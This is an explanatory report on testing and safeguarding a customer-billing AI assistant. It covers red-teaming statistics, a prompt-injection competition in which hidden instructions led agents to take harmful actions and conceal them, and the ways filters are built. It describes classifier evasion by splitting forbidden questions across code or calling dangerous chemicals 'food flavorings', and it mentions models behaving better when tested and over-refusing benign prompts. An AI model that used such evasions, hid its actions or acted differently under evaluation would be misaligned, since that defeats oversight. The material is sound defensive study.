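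A human tester sends a message, reads the reply and adapts. In an automated search, one model writes the message, a judge scores the reply, and the first model revises its message, much as in search-based testing. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present a commercial tool of this kind. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the tool picks from more than 45 attack methods. They estimate that it reduces weeks of work to hours, but this covers building and running the attacks, and people still have to review the findings.

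A count of successes is a poor summary, because 200 of them may have the same cause. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures instead:

- distinct confirmed failures per unit of time;
- the number of threat categories in which the search found something;
- the severity of the failures;
- the share of false positives, which experts estimate from a sample;
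- the share of failures that recur in repeat trials;
- how much the failures differ from known ones.

Finally, the team fixes the problems it found and tests again. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem. If a tester obtained a forbidden refund by claiming that a supervisor had approved it, a new line in the system prompt may stop that claim from working but not a claim that the policy changed yesterday. The retest should therefore include many runs of the original message, some reworded versions, and a fresh search by someone who knows about the fix.

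*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that last step can matter. It examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the largest recent exercises, a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, web pages and program files read by AI agents. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and usually also keep its final reply from revealing this. Software checked the action and a judge checked the reply. The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded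 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Participants still broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

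Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That seems to understate the agents' vulnerability. An attacker can reuse an attack that has already worked, and the 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. The researchers warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

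For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The participants apparently still had more to find, although some later successes reused earlier ones.

### Testers, time and access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. It adds that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make, and whether the model has access to tools.

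*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that shows the effect of skill. About 98% of the 217 active participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. If a company had hired one of these people at random, there is about a 66% chance that the last defence would have appeared to hold. With five people working separately, that chance would have been 0.66⁵, or about 13%, although the defence would have been just as weak.

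The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge. The search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A year later, automated attackers are probably stronger, so the gap between them and humans may have narrowed.

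Automated attackers also vary from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by language models to break into the same computer system. The most dependable model fully broke in on 85% of its runs, so even its runs would have missed the weakness 15% of the time if used singly. But that model never tried reusing a password from one service on another. More runs would have measured its success rate more precisely without revealing that route.

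Red-teaming instructions are easy to overlook because they seem administrative. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then had a model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five target models.

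Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. On the largest target model, a general request to look for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but a request that named a narrower harm succeeded only about 5%, probably because the specific wording triggered refusals.

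The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than one would expect from the number of attacks. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, but any other difference between the texts could also explain the gap. The testers were also programs, and people might respond differently. Still, if the billing team's instructions mention only refunds, the team learns little about privacy from a lack of reported privacy failures.

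### Whether red-teaming is for show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed red-teaming and found no settled meaning for the term. They argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that do little to make anyone safer. Majumdar and colleagues add that most exercises focus too narrowly on the model and neglect the system around it. They call an exercise performative if nobody fixes the problems it finds.

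The best argument for red-teaming is that it finds failures a random sample would almost never contain. Suppose the billing assistant reveals another customer's address when a message combines two unusual requests, and ordinary customers send this combination once in ten million conversations. A random sample of 30,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including it. A tester who suspects that the assistant confuses accounts might find it in an afternoon. Once an attacker knows the combination, its rarity among ordinary customers no longer protects anyone, because the attacker can send it at will.

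Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which supplies examples of bad behaviour and can uncover problems that nobody thought to look for. Such a finding doesn't require an industry-wide standard, because the developers can see the failure for themselves. The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is fair when a company treats a completed exercise as a certificate of safety, but not when the exercise produces a list of defects that then get fixed.

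### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Companies and researchers often reduce a red-teaming exercise to its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. They use this rate to claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound, even when the samples are large.

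Red-teaming tests may use different goals, or goals that don't represent harm at all. One widely cited study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such requests will have a high attack success rate even though few of its answers clearly break the policy.

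Researchers also count repeated attempts differently. In one comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older method 31%. But the new method had 392 chances at each goal, from which a program picked the most promising reply, while the older one had a single final reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

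Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can do by sending plain requests, without any attack, to a small Llama 2 model. When they sampled 50 replies per request at a high temperature, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best elaborate attack in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 tries, but that study used a different judge.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that counting several attempts may give more realistic results for attacks on agents, presumably because a real attacker can try again. But a success rate per attempt and a success rate per goal measure different things, and nobody can compare them without knowing the number of attempts.

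A judge's errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%. On system B, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A billing team that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore use the same goals and number of tries for both, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each.

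### How far a clean result should shift belief

Suppose an exercise finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this should change a team's opinion of its system. The calculation compares an unsafe system, which fails on a share p₁ of test prompts, with an acceptable one, which fails on a smaller share p₀. If n independent prompts produce no failure, the *likelihood ratio* is

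Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of a clean result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of a clean result if it is acceptable. After a clean result, the team multiplies its earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero almost rules out an unsafe system.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the unsafe system fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, then

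Λ = (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

A team that had considered the two equally likely would lower its probability that it has the unsafe system from 50% to about 44%. Passing is almost no evidence of safety because the unsafe system would pass this test 59% of the time.

The same 520 clean prompts are strong evidence if the failure is more common. If an unsafe system fails on 1 in 100 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 200, Λ is 0.07 and the probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to 7%. The unsafe system would pass only about one in 190 such tests. The acceptable system would pass only about 7% of them, so a team should not expect this result often.

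The table extends the example to rarer failures. The last column is for a team that wants the odds to fall by a factor of 100. By Kaur's reasoning, this is the right factor if the team starts from even odds and releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay.

| Failure rates, unsafe and acceptable | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Probability of unsafe, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a 100-fold shift |
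|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 7% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 921,028 |

Kaur compares two systems whose failure rates differ only by a factor of two, but a larger difference would hardly make the task easier when failures are rare. If one system failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the other never failed, 520 clean prompts would give a ratio of 0.59, and the probability that the system being tested is the one that fails would fall only to 37%.

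The formula also applies to a single failure among the 520 prompts. If an unsafe system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, one failure multiplies the odds that the tested system is unsafe by 1.54. If the rate is 1 in 100, one failure multiplies those odds by 0.15, which favours the acceptable system, because an unsafe one would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur is right that, at this rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, but both results favour the acceptable system.

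### Searches that discriminate

Red-teamers don't have to send prompts from a fixed list. Kaur extends the formula to any search by replacing the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that the search finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. An acceptable system can still fail occasionally, so q₀ is rarely zero.

Suppose a skilled tester with two days would find a serious failure in 90% of unsafe versions of the billing assistant and in 10% of acceptable ones. If the tester finds none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and a 50% probability that the assistant is unsafe falls to 10%. At the 1 in 1,000 rate, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to lower the probability as much.

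Now suppose a more aggressive search also finds failures in 90% of unsafe versions, but in 85% of acceptable ones too. If it finds nothing, the odds that the version is unsafe are multiplied by 0.1 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67. Five such searches without a finding multiply the odds by 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one clean search by the first tester. Finding a failure is also weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06, compared with nine for the first tester.

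Both searches have a 90% attack success rate on unsafe systems, so that rate can't show which search is worth more. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, and real exercises almost never report either probability. The billing team could estimate q₁ by planting a fault, such as a system prompt that allows refunds after the deadline, and asking testers to find it without telling them what it is. It could estimate q₀ using a version it has good reason to trust.

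A few trials would give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine of ten testers found the planted fault, the true q₁ could plausibly be as low as 55%. A clean search would then only halve the odds of a fault, even with q₀ at 10%. The planted fault may also be easier to find than the unknown ones. If the model shows evaluation awareness and behaves better during the search, a clean result lowers the odds by less than the formula gives.

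### The assumption of independent trials

Kaur's formula multiplies the same ratio n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts come from about 21 templates with 25 variations each, and the correlation within a template is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts (520 divided by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4).

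This weakens even the favourable case. At failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.07 to about 0.46. Kaur calls this correction approximate and prefers a model in which the failure rate varies between templates, which gives about 0.28. The probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to about 32% with the approximate correction and about 22% with Kaur's preferred model, compared with 7% under the uncorrected formula.

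In an adaptive search, a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out only one trial, because the messages depend on one another. A second trial would need a different tester, or a program with a new random seed, starting with no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

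For the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68–4.96% for the success rate in one group of scenarios, about as narrow as 90,000 independent attempts would justify. But the attempts were not independent, because participants copied and adapted attacks that worked. One person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. If each participant's work counts as one trial, the whole competition had at most 464 independent trials, and fewer if participants drew on the same published techniques.

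### From a failure to a failure rate

A red team that finds one failure and can reproduce it has proved that the assistant can fail in this way. The proof doesn't depend on how the team chose the input, how many attempts it made or whether those attempts were independent, but someone does have to confirm that the judge was right. The failure doesn't have to recur every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. If a message draws out private data in five of 100 runs, the team still has to fix the defect.

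But the team can't work out from its success rate how often the billing assistant will fail in use, because that also depends on how many people attack it and how. Suppose the testers succeed in 3% of their attempts. If 200 people with the same skill each attack the assistant once in a month, there will be about six failures. If one of them publishes a message that works half the time and 5,000 people each send it once, there will be about 2,500. In a month when nobody attacks, the same assistant will have no failures of this kind.

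A red-teaming exercise in which no attack succeeds also leaves the failure rate unknown. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on failures under another unless there is a reason to link the two. A random sample provides that link for ordinary customers but not for attackers, who follow no operational profile.

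## Restricting what the application accepts and does

A team can also reduce the effect of untested inputs by limiting which messages the assistant answers and what its answers can cause. Some of these limits hold for every possible message because ordinary code enforces them. Others rely on a model to recognise what to block, so the team has to measure how often the model fails.

### Permissions that ordinary code enforces

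The billing assistant can't issue a refund, whatever the customer writes, because it has no tool that changes an account. The model might write "I've refunded your late fee", but no code connects those words to the payment system. The lack of a tool is the kind of reason Dijkstra wanted for his multiplier, because it is part of how the mechanism works and holds for all 10^20 messages the customer could send. A programmer can confirm it by reading the code and running a few conventional tests.

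The same approach protects other customers' data. If the tool that fetches the account summary took the account number from the model, a customer could try to get the assistant to request someone else's summary, and the team would have to estimate how often that works. If the code instead takes the number from the customer's login, the model cannot request another account's summary. Such limits are especially useful against attackers. Participants in the prompt-injection competition successfully attacked all 13 models at least once, but even an attacker who controls every word the model writes can't use a permission the model was never given.

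| Property of the billing assistant | What it depends on | Holds for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot issue a refund | No tool changes accounts | Yes |
| It fetches only the customer's own account | Code takes the number from the login | Yes |
| It stops after 15 customer messages | Code counts them and calls staff | Yes |
| It never promises a forbidden refund | Instructions, training and filters | No |
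| It states the refund policy correctly | Document search and the model's reading | No |
| It hands over everyone who needs staff | The model's judgement | No |

Each "yes" assumes that the code is correct and that nobody later adds a tool that breaks the rule.

Suppose the company does add a refund tool. The model can then propose a refund, and ordinary code checks that the fee belongs to this customer, is at most 30 days old and hasn't been refunded before. No conversation can cause a refund outside those rules. The code can also limit the total damage. If a late fee is $10 and the code allows at most 500 refunds a day, even an attacker who fully controls the assistant can make it refund only $5,000 a day.

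Permissions limit what the assistant can do, but a customer can also lose money by believing what it writes. For example, the assistant could still wrongly tell a customer that it is too late to claim for a 12-day-old fee.

### Fixed replies and approved documents

Having the model write fewer replies can reduce wrong statements. A *router* is a program that classifies each message and decides what should handle it. vLLM (2026) describes one that sits between users and a group of models, chooses which model answers, and screens messages for attacks and personal data. The billing team's router could answer "How do I pay by bank transfer?" with a reply staff wrote in advance.

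The team can check a fixed reply once, and no wording of the question can change its text. The remaining risk is that the router picks the wrong reply. If it sends 40% of a million monthly conversations to fixed replies and is wrong in 0.5% of those, 2,000 customers a month get a correct statement that doesn't answer their question. Usually that is only annoying, but a customer who asks about a 40-day-old fee and receives the standard text about refunds might conclude that the fee is refundable.

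A router can also turn away questions that have nothing to do with billing. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a narrower deployment makes a nearly complete list of failures more plausible. However, the deployment stays narrow only to the extent that the router recognizes unrelated questions. Customers also mix subjects, for example by asking about a dead husband's last bill and his pension in one message. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends separate tests with out-of-domain questions, to check that the application responds suitably and doesn't make up an answer.

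For the questions that remain, the team can tell the model to answer only from approved documents. Microsoft (2023), describing its new Bing search engine, calls a response *grounded* if the input sources support its statements. Restricting the model to approved documents helps with a common problem, where it recalls a typical refund policy from its training instead of this company's policy. It doesn't help if the retrieval step finds the wrong passage, such as one about returned goods, if the model misreads the right passage, or if the document is out of date. The model may also not follow the instruction, which is only text in the prompt. IMDA recommends testing the retrieval step separately, which can show whether a wrong answer came from retrieval or from the model.

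If the assistant shows the relevant policy rule in a quotation box, code can check that the text appears word for word in the current policy and refuse to display it otherwise. The box then contains only real rules, whatever the customer writes, although the quoted rule may not be the one that applies to that customer.

### The cap on Bing conversations

Conversation length is an obvious thing to limit, because each message multiplies the possible inputs and models tend to become less reliable when they receive facts piece by piece. Microsoft limited it in February 2023, soon after opening a chat version of Bing to the public, after the chatbot had behaved bizarrely in long sessions. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the incidents, says the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other.

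Microsoft limited Bing users to five turns per session and 50 per day because, according to its post *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the conversation.

Microsoft supported the limit with usage data. It wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages are 25 turns, so the second figure doesn't show how many conversations had between six and 24 turns, which the cap also cut short.

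Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day after a backlash on social media. Microsoft also acknowledged that people might find it hard to anticipate when they would have to start again, and added a turn counter below each reply. By 1 June the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

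The cap certainly ended the very long sessions, because code enforced it. It's less clear how many bad replies the cap prevented, or whether the later increases were safe because the model had improved.

A five-message cap would be a poor fit for a billing assistant. At Nubank, it would have interrupted the 24% of support conversations in which the customer sent six or more messages. It also wouldn't prevent the loss of reliability, which can appear with just two messages. A later limit that passes the whole conversation to a member of staff would probably inconvenience customers less than one that makes them start over.

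### Filters and what they cost

A *filter* checks a message before the model answers it, or a reply before the customer sees it, and blocks what it classifies as unacceptable. Many filters are themselves language models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating filters. However, Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its own filters, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

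*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic wrote down categories of permitted and forbidden content, used them to generate artificial training examples, and trained two filters. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. Many other filters need the complete reply, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) points out, so an application that uses one must either make the user wait or show unchecked text.

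Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how attackers got past both filters. Some split a forbidden question across several functions in some code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless when filtered without the question. Anthropic therefore switched to an *exchange classifier*, a single filter that checks the reply together with the question.

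This cost about 50% more to run, so the next version checked conversations in two steps. A small filter read everything and passed suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, the first step is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations. For these, the system used a weighted average of the scores from both steps to decide whether to block.

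Red-teamers attacked each version with eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the version to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious holes per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
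| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two steps | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two steps with a probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The security gain is less certain because the red-teamers found only 13 holes in 695,000 attempts on the first generation and one in 198,000 on the last. If the last version were only as secure as the first, they would have found 3.7 holes on average in that many attempts, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as secure as the exchange classifier, that chance would have been almost half. The attempts also weren't independent, which weakens the comparison further. Experts outside the main exercise, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks on the two-step version that worked across the test questions.

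Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version of their filters refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the filters Anthropic originally reported, which also added 23% to computing costs. But their own rebuild of the first-generation filters refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the new design. These rates include justified refusals, so the final version wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

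A catch rate is harder to give because it depends on which attacks the filter faces. On about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, the best probe working alone missed roughly 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of filter, which helps staff review stored conversations for 14 kinds of harm. When allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items, it catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. A 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking live conversations, because at a million conversations a month it could block up to 50,000 legitimate ones, compared with 500 at a rate of 0.05%.

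These filters would all miss most of the billing assistant's failures, because a polite reply with the wrong refund period contains nothing harmful on its face. The team would need a filter that also takes the policy and the account summary as input. The team's judge could do this, but it would block about 20,000 acceptable conversations a month to stop 1,800 failures.

### Two filters with the same blind spots

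Companies usually stack several defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. It is tempting to multiply their miss rates. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of forbidden requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

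If B works as well on the requests that A missed as on the others, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of forbidden requests. Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, A misses 100 and B catches 90 of those, leaving 10.

But A may have missed many of the 100 because they were in Spanish slang, and B may have learned from the same mostly English examples. If B misses 60 of them, 6% of forbidden requests get through. In the worst case, B misses all 100 and adds no protection. When two filters each miss 10%, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, two filters would let through 4.5%, more than four times the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates.

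Filters that work in different ways seem to miss fewer of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, a persistent attacker reduces this advantage by changing a message until it passes both filters.

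How two filters are combined determines which of their errors add up. If either filter can block a message, their wrongful refusals add up, so two filters that each wrongly block 0.1% of messages can together wrongly block up to 0.2%. If the system blocks a message only when both filters flag it, the misses add up, so two independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would let through 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The first step of a two-step filter therefore has to flag messages very readily, and Anthropic set its first step to flag the vast majority of its stored attacks.

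### Filters that fail under load

These rates apply only when the filter runs. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) describes load tests by Reflection AI, the company behind Iris Content Guard, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers. With 64 simultaneous users, the server's standard memory clean-up dropped 18.38% of safety checks. After the developers protected the relevant memory, the server dropped none in a six-hour run that produced 59.95 million tokens. These figures come from stress tests of one server program, so another system may drop a different share, but a team can't assume that its own drops none.

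A filter that catches 90% of failures but runs on only 81.6% of replies catches about 73% of failures overall, so it misses 27% instead of 10%. Two filters on the same overloaded server may also fail to run on the same replies, which makes their misses more correlated.

Ordinary code can remove this risk. The program that displays replies can wait for the filter to score each reply and, if no score arrives in time, show a fixed apology and call a member of staff. An overload then causes delays rather than unchecked answers. AI in Testing Daily recommends testing this case, which the billing team could do by switching off the filter on a test server and checking that no replies appear.

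Server load can also change whether a model refuses a request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* retested 55 cases in which the verdict seemed likely to change depending on how the server grouped requests. The verdict changed in 22 cases with standard software, and in none with software that gives the same result however it groups requests. These were selected cases, and a separate test of how requests are combined found no overall effect, so the problem is probably rare. It still makes sense to test refusals on the server set-up that customers will use.

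### Declining and handing over

When the assistant blocks its own reply, it can decline to answer or hand the conversation to staff. With the judge as a filter, staff would receive 21,760 conversations a month. At five minutes each, that is about 1,800 hours of work, or one hour for each failure prevented. The company might accept that much work to prevent wrong statements about what a customer owes, but not to prevent awkward phrasing.

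Refusing to answer costs the company less and can look good in a test, because a refusal contains no false statements about the bill. IMDA's tests for undesirable content and data leakage therefore also check whether the application is too conservative.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a very high rate in one group of users. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, regularly sends models 542 biology prompts by expert writers, some hazardous and some benign. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts in October and about 57% in early November. These prompts are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so the model might still refuse very few requests in ordinary traffic, but it would often refuse a biologist who works on those subjects. Similarly, a billing filter that checks for signs of fraud might rarely block anyone overall and still block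 most of the customers who are trying to report fraud. Refusal rates can also change within a month, as they did here, so a team can't rely on an old measurement.

### Choosing how strict to be

Suppose a program gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 1, and the assistant hands over the conversation whenever the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold is stricter. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a rule of the same name for choosing the threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

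The team first collects n labelled conversations, called the calibration set. For each level of strictness λ, it works out the *loss* in every conversation. Here the loss is 1 if the assistant answers and the answer is a failure, and 0 if the answer is acceptable or the assistant hands over. Let R(λ) be the average loss, B the largest possible loss (here 1) and α the target. The team picks the least strict setting at which

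n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss in the next conversation is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the team already knew the next conversation and chose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 conversations was at most α. The new conversation is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The team doesn't actually know the new conversation, so the rule adds B/(n + 1), the most that conversation could contribute to the average. The resulting setting is therefore the same or stricter, and because a stricter setting never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

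Suppose the billing team has 4,999 labelled conversations and a target of 0.2%. With k failures among the answered conversations, the left side of the rule is (k + 1)/5,000, so the team can allow at most nine failures.

| Hand over if the score is above | Conversations answered | Failures among them | (k + 1)/5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never hand over) | 4,999 | 60 | 1.22% |
| 0.5 | 4,700 | 31 | 0.64% |
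| 0.2 | 4,300 | 9 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.08% |

The team would choose 0.2, and the assistant would hand over about 14% of conversations.

A stricter target requires more data. For a target of 0.1%, a calibration set of n conversations with no failures must satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so n must be at least 999. If the set contains one failure, n must be at least 1,999. With fewer than 999 conversations, no setting satisfies the inequality, and the rule defaults to the strictest setting, which sends every customer to staff.

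The rule of three requires about 3,000 clean conversations to support the same figure of 1 in 1,000. Conformal risk control needs only a third as many because its guarantee is weaker: it covers only the average failure rate over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, whereas the rule of three gives 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate. A team with 999 clean conversations can't rule out a true failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a month instead of the 1,000 it aimed for.

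Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a program that marks growths in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of each growth. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Some splits therefore missed more than 11%, although part of this spread is noise from the 781 images they used for checking.

#### When the guarantee fails

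The guarantee requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss in any conversation. This holds if the team counts only wrong answers. If the team also counts needless handovers as failures, a stricter setting can increase the loss, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these cases if the procedure is stable. Roughly, a procedure is stable if adding or removing one conversation hardly affects the result.

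*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that when the setting governs which actions a system takes, making it stricter may not always reduce the expected loss. In a conversation with several turns, a stricter billing assistant might ask for the date of a fee instead of answering. The customer's next message would then change, and the stored conversation can't show how it would have continued. The team would therefore have to calibrate each setting on conversations held under that setting.

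The labels must also be right. If a judge supplies them, the guarantee covers only what the judge would flag.

The next conversation must also come from the same source as the calibration set. If a price increase brings in more questions the assistant often gets wrong, its failure rate can rise above the target even with the same threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for such a shift by weighting the calibration cases, but the team has to know or estimate how much more common each kind of conversation has become. It usually learns this only by monitoring use after release.

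Attackers deliberately break this condition by looking for messages that produce a wrong answer with a low risk score. A calibration set of ordinary customers' messages contains few or none of these. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version for adversarial changes that replaces each loss with the worst loss over a specified set of changes to the input. A team could compute this for, say, 50 rewordings of every message, but the guarantee would cover only those rewordings, and an attacker can write a different one. Against attackers, the billing company can rely more on the application's lack of a refund tool than on any threshold.

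## Deciding to release, releasing in stages and monitoring use

Even a billing assistant that hands over its riskiest conversations will sometimes tell a customer something false, so somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to release. The evidence is usually mixed. The team might have a clean random sample of 3,000 conversations, a forecast from replays, two defects found by red-teamers and a support manager's complaint about the new tone. Averaging these into one score would let a pleasant tone offset a wrong bill.

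### A limit for each kind of failure

The team can instead rank the possible failures by severity, set a limit for each, and release the assistant only if it meets every limit. The limits in this table are invented.

| Failure | Main evidence | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Shows another customer's data | Code review, conventional tests, red-teaming | No known way to cause it |
| Gives materially wrong billing advice | Random sample of conversations | 95% upper bound below 0.1% |
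| Wrongly says a problem is resolved | Same sample, checked against staff records | 95% upper bound below 0.1% |
| Hands over customers it could have helped | Comparison with the current version | At most 2 percentage points more often |
| Uses awkward wording | Reviewers' notes | No limit, but the team keeps a record |

The second and third rows follow the form of Zhao's reliability claim. The record should include the exact configuration it covers and the changes that would void the decision.

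Each added limit makes it more likely that a good version fails by chance. If a version that deserves to pass has a 90% chance of meeting each of four limits, and the tests are independent, it meets all four only 66% of the time. A team that hasn't planned for this will be tempted to loosen a limit once it sees the results. Larger samples reduce this risk, and so does setting limits only for failures serious enough to stop a release.

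### Singapore's Starter Kit

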